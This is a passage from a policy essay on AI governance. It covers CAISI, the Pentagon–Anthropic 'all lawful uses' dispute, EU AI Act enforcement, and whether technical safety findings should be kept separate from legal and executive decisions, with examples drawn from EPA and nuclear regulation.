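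CAISI would also need to grow. Rasser counts roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024. One bill would raise its budget to $20 million a year, and a draft of another would authorise $100 million, according to Transformer. More money would pay for better tests, but officials could still disregard the results unless the law changed.

Recent changes have brought CAISI closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. CAISI also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News'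 *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The official's explanation has some merit, because decision-makers who ignored the testers in June may listen to them more if they work closer together. But working closer together may also make it harder for the testers to report that a favoured company's model is unsafe, or that a disfavoured company's model is fine. Publishing the findings would be the simplest check on that pressure, but the administration has stopped their publication.

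### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was already in court with the government over a different question, whether a customer may use a model for anything the law allows. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded AI contracts to Anthropic and three other developers. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted that it allow "all lawful uses".

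The Pentagon argued that a private company should not dictate military operations. Commanders answer to Congress and the courts, which set the limits on what the armed forces may do, while a supplier answers to its shareholders and could change its rules in the middle of a war.

Anthropic's two exclusions rested on different kinds of judgement. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. That is mostly a technical claim, which better models or tests could overturn. On surveillance, Anthropic objected to bulk processing of commercial location and web-browsing data, some of which the government can lawfully buy, because it worried that Claude would do this too well. More testing would not change that objection, because it concerns what the law ought to allow.

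Legality alone is a poor limit for the first kind of use. Suppose the law permits an autonomous drone and the model guiding it misidentifies one target in fifty. A military lawyer's approval would not lower that error rate, and the developer may be the only party that knows it. The Pentagon could fairly answer that its own directive on autonomous weapons has long required realistic testing and senior review, and that its engineers know battlefield conditions better than Anthropic's do. A contract could use both kinds of knowledge by requiring the developer to hand over its evidence on reliability, an independent test body to measure the error rate in the intended use, and a named official to accept the remaining risk in writing.

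The Pentagon has the better argument about who should set the rule on surveillance. If the law on buying personal data is too loose, Congress should tighten it for every supplier. Anthropic may still decline to sell a service it finds objectionable, as most companies may. Its refusal would block only the use of its own product, and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term that eWeek describes as typically reserved for hostile foreign entities. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in government work, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

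Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's ban because the record supported an inference of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, reasoning that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during the conflict with Iran. This ruling probably did not overturn Lin's order, although eWeek reports that it did. Appeals from California go to a different court, and the passage eWeek quotes reads like a refusal to suspend the designation in a separate case. Tom's Hardware counted two active lawsuits in May.

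Neither ruling decided who should judge whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. Lin focused on punishment for speech, and the D.C. Circuit on the harm of forcing a supplier on an army at war. Anthropic was still contesting the designation in mid-June, and it is unclear whether either court has since issued a final judgment. By July the two sides had reached what Bove called an "uneasy truce".

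### The European Union's division of work

The EU's AI Act assigns technical warnings and binding decisions to different bodies and sets out the steps between them. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's stricter category for models with systemic risk.

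The alert does not bind the Commission, which may also act without one. The Commission can demand documents from the developer, and if those are not enough it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

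Under this procedure, a report like Amazon's would have gone to officials who could demand the evidence and have experts test it. If the Commission then restricted the model against the experts' advice, the *Pfizer* rule would probably require it to rebut that advice with evidence of similar weight. The panel has less protection against inaction, because the Commission can decide not to act on an alert. The procedure may also be too slow for a fault that attackers could exploit within days.

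The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a formal case, and three months would be a short time to finish one. The Fable 5 order had cut off European users. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to depend less on American models as a result.

### Other bodies and laws

| Body or rule | What it can do | Can it stop a release? |
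|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require an export licence | In effect, though the legal basis is disputed |
| CAISI | Test models that developers share | No |
| European Commission | Demand information, evaluate, restrict, fine | Yes, in the EU |
| EU scientific panel | Send an alert | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and advise government | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | Require disclosure; in Illinois, audits as well | Apparently not |
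| White House accord | Record companies' promises | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal policy | No such power announced |

The UK AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer credits it with more influence than CAISI. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. Developers have reason to keep inviting testers who find real faults, but they could still release a model without fixing them.

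The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Under the Illinois law, an auditor might discover that a developer had ignored its own framework only after the model had been on sale for months.

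The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September. They promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their own boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding", so if an auditor reports a dangerous fault, nobody is legally required to act on it.

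Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies and the public and to keep the United States ahead. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), it is unclear what Clayton's appointment means for the industry. The other named leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research arm. None of them runs CAISI or the export-control bureau. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, has publicly attacked Anthropic, so he should leave the technical judgement to someone else if the group ever advises on one of that company's models.

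## The argument for separation, premise by premise

Anyone who wants to stop lawyers, executives or ministers from altering a technical finding relies on an argument with four premises:

1. People can tell legal questions from technical ones well enough to assign them to different offices.
2. People who are expert in one kind of question are unreliable judges of the other.
3. Anyone who controls both answers can present one kind of question as the other to escape a check.
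4. Separating the two costs less than the errors it prevents.

If all four premises hold, an organisation should give the two kinds of question to different people and stop either group from changing the other's answer, but each premise has serious critics.

### Whether the questions can be told apart

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, doubts that there is a natural border between science and policy. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew up principles for deciding whether a chemical causes cancer. According to Jasanoff's *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (1992), a pesticide maker asked the agency to submit these principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review, and the EPA responded that they were policy. Yet in proceedings against two of the company's pesticides, the agency asked the judge to accept the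 same principles as facts.

Jasanoff concludes that drawing the boundary was "an intensely political undertaking". She finds that the National Research Council also wavered in its 1983 report, where it told agencies to keep assessment distinct from policy but accepted that the two overlap.

*The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) describes how agencies exaggerate the role of science in setting a standard and so avoid answering for the policy choices in it. When an agency extrapolates from high doses of formaldehyde in mice to low doses in people, for example, the result looks like a measurement, even though it depends on which extrapolation method was chosen. Some officials do this unintentionally because they think standard-setting is mostly science. Others do it deliberately, partly because courts defer more readily to scientific findings than to policy choices.

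*The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad 2003) called Wagner's thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases". Conrad was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, whose members had some reason to welcome an attack on the EPA's claims to scientific authority.

Wagner's remedy is more separation. She would amend the Administrative Procedure Act to require agencies to list each point where the science could not settle the question, what they chose there and why. Courts would check that the list was accurate and then defer heavily to the choices. Jasanoff's history suggests that this could backfire. When the EPA spelled out its assumptions, opponents attacked them one by one, and the agency struggled to defend any basis for acting. But the EPA never had the extra deference that Wagner would give agencies in return for disclosing their choices, so its experience does not fully test her proposal.

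Jasanoff found that the EPA did better when it took narrow disputes to a group that both scientists and politicians trusted. In 1981 it had defended its decision not to regulate formaldehyde by citing a "science court" made up mainly of industry experts and its own staff, which persuaded few critics. When the industry later produced studies suggesting that low doses were less dangerous than the EPA assumed, the agency consulted its Science Advisory Board, which refused to take the agency's word and asked for stronger support. The EPA then convened a panel of experts, who concluded that the new results needed more validation, and this settled the matter at least for a while.

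Lemos and Kirchhoff's *Boundary Organizations* describes a broader shift in the same direction, with the emphasis moving from total separation to arrangements that connect scientists with decision-makers while keeping either from dominating the other.

The best reply to Jasanoff is therefore to give mixed questions to a mixed panel. At the AI company with the disputed update, two engineers and a lawyer could decide together whether it was a "substantial modification". They would sign one written finding that set out the facts, their reading of the rule, how each affected the outcome and any disagreements. The US nuclear regulator's licensing boards already combine legal and technical expertise. G42, an Emirati AI company, has a similar mix on its governance board, which includes the general counsel, the head of technology risk and two officials responsible for AI safety and ethics, according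 to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

Even with this reply, Jasanoff is partly right, because some questions will never belong wholly to one profession. But her evidence also supports the worry about relabelling. The EPA could call its principles policy in one forum and fact in another because it chose the label both times. If people negotiate the boundary between policy and fact, it matters a good deal who takes part.

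### The right to decide and the right to rewrite

Legal and technical experts can be reliable in each other's fields. The nuclear engineers who objected to the BWRX-300 letter argued mostly about legal history, and some of their points were good. But Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, claims that courts and agencies sometimes lack the competence to judge disputes over good science. This is enough to justify denying lawyers the final say on test results and engineers the final say on statutes.

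But an organisation could accept all this and still put one person in charge. That person would hear the lawyers and the engineers, weigh the benefits of going ahead, and take the blame if it went wrong. Someone has to make that overall judgement, and dividing it between two offices may leave nobody responsible for it.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes further by recommending that a single national project to build artificial general intelligence have a civilian-led board of technical experts who can assess safety cases. Congress would give the board legal authority to permit or forbid important steps, so the same people would judge the evidence and make the binding decision.

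Critics of expert power object that nobody elected the experts. Jasanoff (2020) argues in *Judgment Under Siege* that risk assessments typically have no single correct answer that everyone accepts. An expert with the final say on such an assessment is partly deciding how much danger other people must live with.

Wagner recognized this objection to her own most radical proposal. Under it, a task force of scientists, officials and representatives of interested groups would set a standard for a toxic substance without having to take public comments or face an appeal in court. She thought this would shorten delays and remove many of the incentives for the charade. But she doubted that so few people could represent the public's values, or that Americans would accept the arrangement.

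Both objections are about who should decide, and separation allows several answers. An accountable head can keep the right to decide as long as she may not rewrite the assessment. The chief executive of the AI company may release the update, but he may not change the engineers' "one in twenty" to "one in fifty" or have their report withdrawn. When Kathleen Sebelius overruled the US drug regulator on emergency contraception, the regulator's finding stayed on the record, so a judge could compare it with her reasons.

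This distinction also helps answer the democratic objection, because voters can hardly hold a minister to account for accepting a risk if her staff have edited the estimate of it to match her decision.

A ban on editing would not be enough, because an official can also influence an assessment before it is written. Shuttle programme managers refused engineers' requests for images of Columbia in orbit, and Canada's cabinet removed the president of its nuclear regulator after the Chalk River dispute. Assessors therefore need some protection for their jobs and their access to evidence. The proposed AGI board would judge safety cases written by technical teams, which could fit this arrangement provided the board could not make the teams change their findings.

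Experts could still hide value choices inside the assessment. Wagner's more modest proposal would make this harder. An agency would work out two standards, one based on the most cautious assumptions scientists find plausible and the other on the least cautious, and publish the economic consequences of each. She cites two risk estimates for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, that differed by a factor of 35,000. An official who has to publish a range that wide cannot plausibly claim that science alone determined the standard.

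### What separation costs

Critics also say that separation causes delay, spreads responsibility too thinly and makes organisations too cautious. Wagner gives some of the few relevant figures on delay. She calculated that by 1987 US agencies had issued fewer than 15 per cent of the necessary standards for toxic substances under laws that required a scientific judgement about safe levels. Agencies issued, on average, three times as many final standards in the same time under laws that required them to rely on available technology instead.

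The EPA's programme for hazardous air pollutants shows how bad the delay could become. Jasanoff reports that the agency tried to base its limit for vinyl chloride on the best available technology, but lawsuits forced it to go back to defining a safe level. After the second lawsuit, it issued only one more standard before 1990, when Congress ordered technology-based controls for 189 pollutants.

These figures are weak evidence against separation, because they mostly reflect what happens when agencies wait for science to identify a safe level. An agency whose lawyers and scientists worked in the same office could have the same problem. Wagner blames part of the delay on agencies disguising policy as science, which is a failure to separate the two. Her 15 per cent also depends on how many substances needed a standard. She took that number from a congressional research office's list of significant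 candidates, and a shorter list would have made the agencies look better.

Excess caution is harder to measure. A safety office that takes the blame for accidents but not for delays has an incentive to refuse permission. For years the EPA assumed that dioxin had no safe dose, while European and Canadian regulators assumed that low doses posed no risk to people. The EPA began to reconsider only after an international scientific meeting agreed on how dioxin acts in the body. This shows that the agency was slow to change its position, but it doesn't show that its caution was wrong. The isotope shortage at Chalk River is a clearer example of harm from stopping.

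Responsibility can become diffused when a decision needs many signatures and each signatory assumes someone else has checked the difficult part. Naming one person to decide and recording what each of the others actually judged should prevent most of this. These measures would do less about the slow legal reviews that former nuclear officials complained about to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

The evidence for the benefits is thin too. The Columbia board compared a few successful organisations with others that may have differed in many ways. No study seems to compare delays and accidents at otherwise similar organisations with and without separation.

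Whether separation is worth its cost depends heavily on that missing evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a separate safety review costs a developer $10 million in delay per release and stops one serious flaw per 100 releases that would otherwise have got through. The developer then spends $1 billion per flaw stopped, which is worthwhile only if such a flaw would do more than $1 billion of harm. If the review stops ten flaws per 100 releases, the cost falls to $100 million each. Separation is therefore probably worth its cost where a mistake could kill many people. For lesser hazards the case is unproven, and a company could reasonably use a lighter review.

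### Whether the argument applies to AI

AI developers have fewer settled technical standards than nuclear engineers or drug reviewers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for building safety cases for frontier AI as nascent and treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

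Without an agreed standard, engineers' findings are less reliable than those of an established field and probably contain more hidden choices about acceptable risk, which weakens the argument for letting engineers block a release. But the argument for preserving their original findings is stronger, because an outsider with no standard to compare a finding with may have no other way to notice that someone softened it.

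The speed of AI development also weakens the argument, because each review takes up much of the time between model releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the average gap between major releases at about 110 days. Even a rapid review by internal auditors, the staff who report to the board on whether a company's controls work, takes six to eight weeks, or roughly 40 to 50 per cent of that gap.

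An outside review can take longer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months examining one safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. At that pace, a review might finish only when the next model is released. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition. They found substantial problems, but could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

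Some checks on separation do not have to happen before every release. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes who may approve or override a decision. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, with results that stay valid longest. A yearly audit could establish whether executives had altered any safety findings, but not whether those findings were right. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not fixed.

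The strongest reason to apply the argument to AI is that developers judge their own products. A nuclear utility submits its assessment to a regulator with its own engineers and lawyers, whereas an AI developer usually builds the model, tests it, interprets the rule and earns the revenue. Wagner wrote in 2005 that scientists want disinterested colleagues to vet their work, but this arrangement provides no disinterested reviewers.

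Few developers have made up for this with internal checks. The median score for risk governance among the 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues was 20 per cent. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25 per cent for a board committee that oversees risk. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. The scores cover published commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse. But a company that combined the best governance commitments of all 12 would score 75 per cent, which suggests that companies could close much of the gap if they chose to.

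Separating lawyers from engineers inside a developer would help, but the company would still pay both. Gomez and colleagues warn that outsiders may see a purely internal audit as "marking one's own homework". They prefer an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent experts to verify developers' safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The EU's code of practice already requires companies that sign it to report to their boards on how well they manage systemic risks, but lets them choose who makes the assessment.

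American AI developers also don't need an operating licence, whereas a nuclear utility could lose permission to run its reactor if its executives edited its engineers' findings. An AI developer's chief executive may also be able to amend the framework that protects the engineers. This weakens the argument for separation, because separation prevents few errors if the person it restrains can abolish it. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer can avoid the penalty by removing the commitment from the framework first.

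*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. Developers would then have a permission they could lose. Until then, a developer's board could require its own approval for any change to the safety engineers' powers, and publish the change before the next release.
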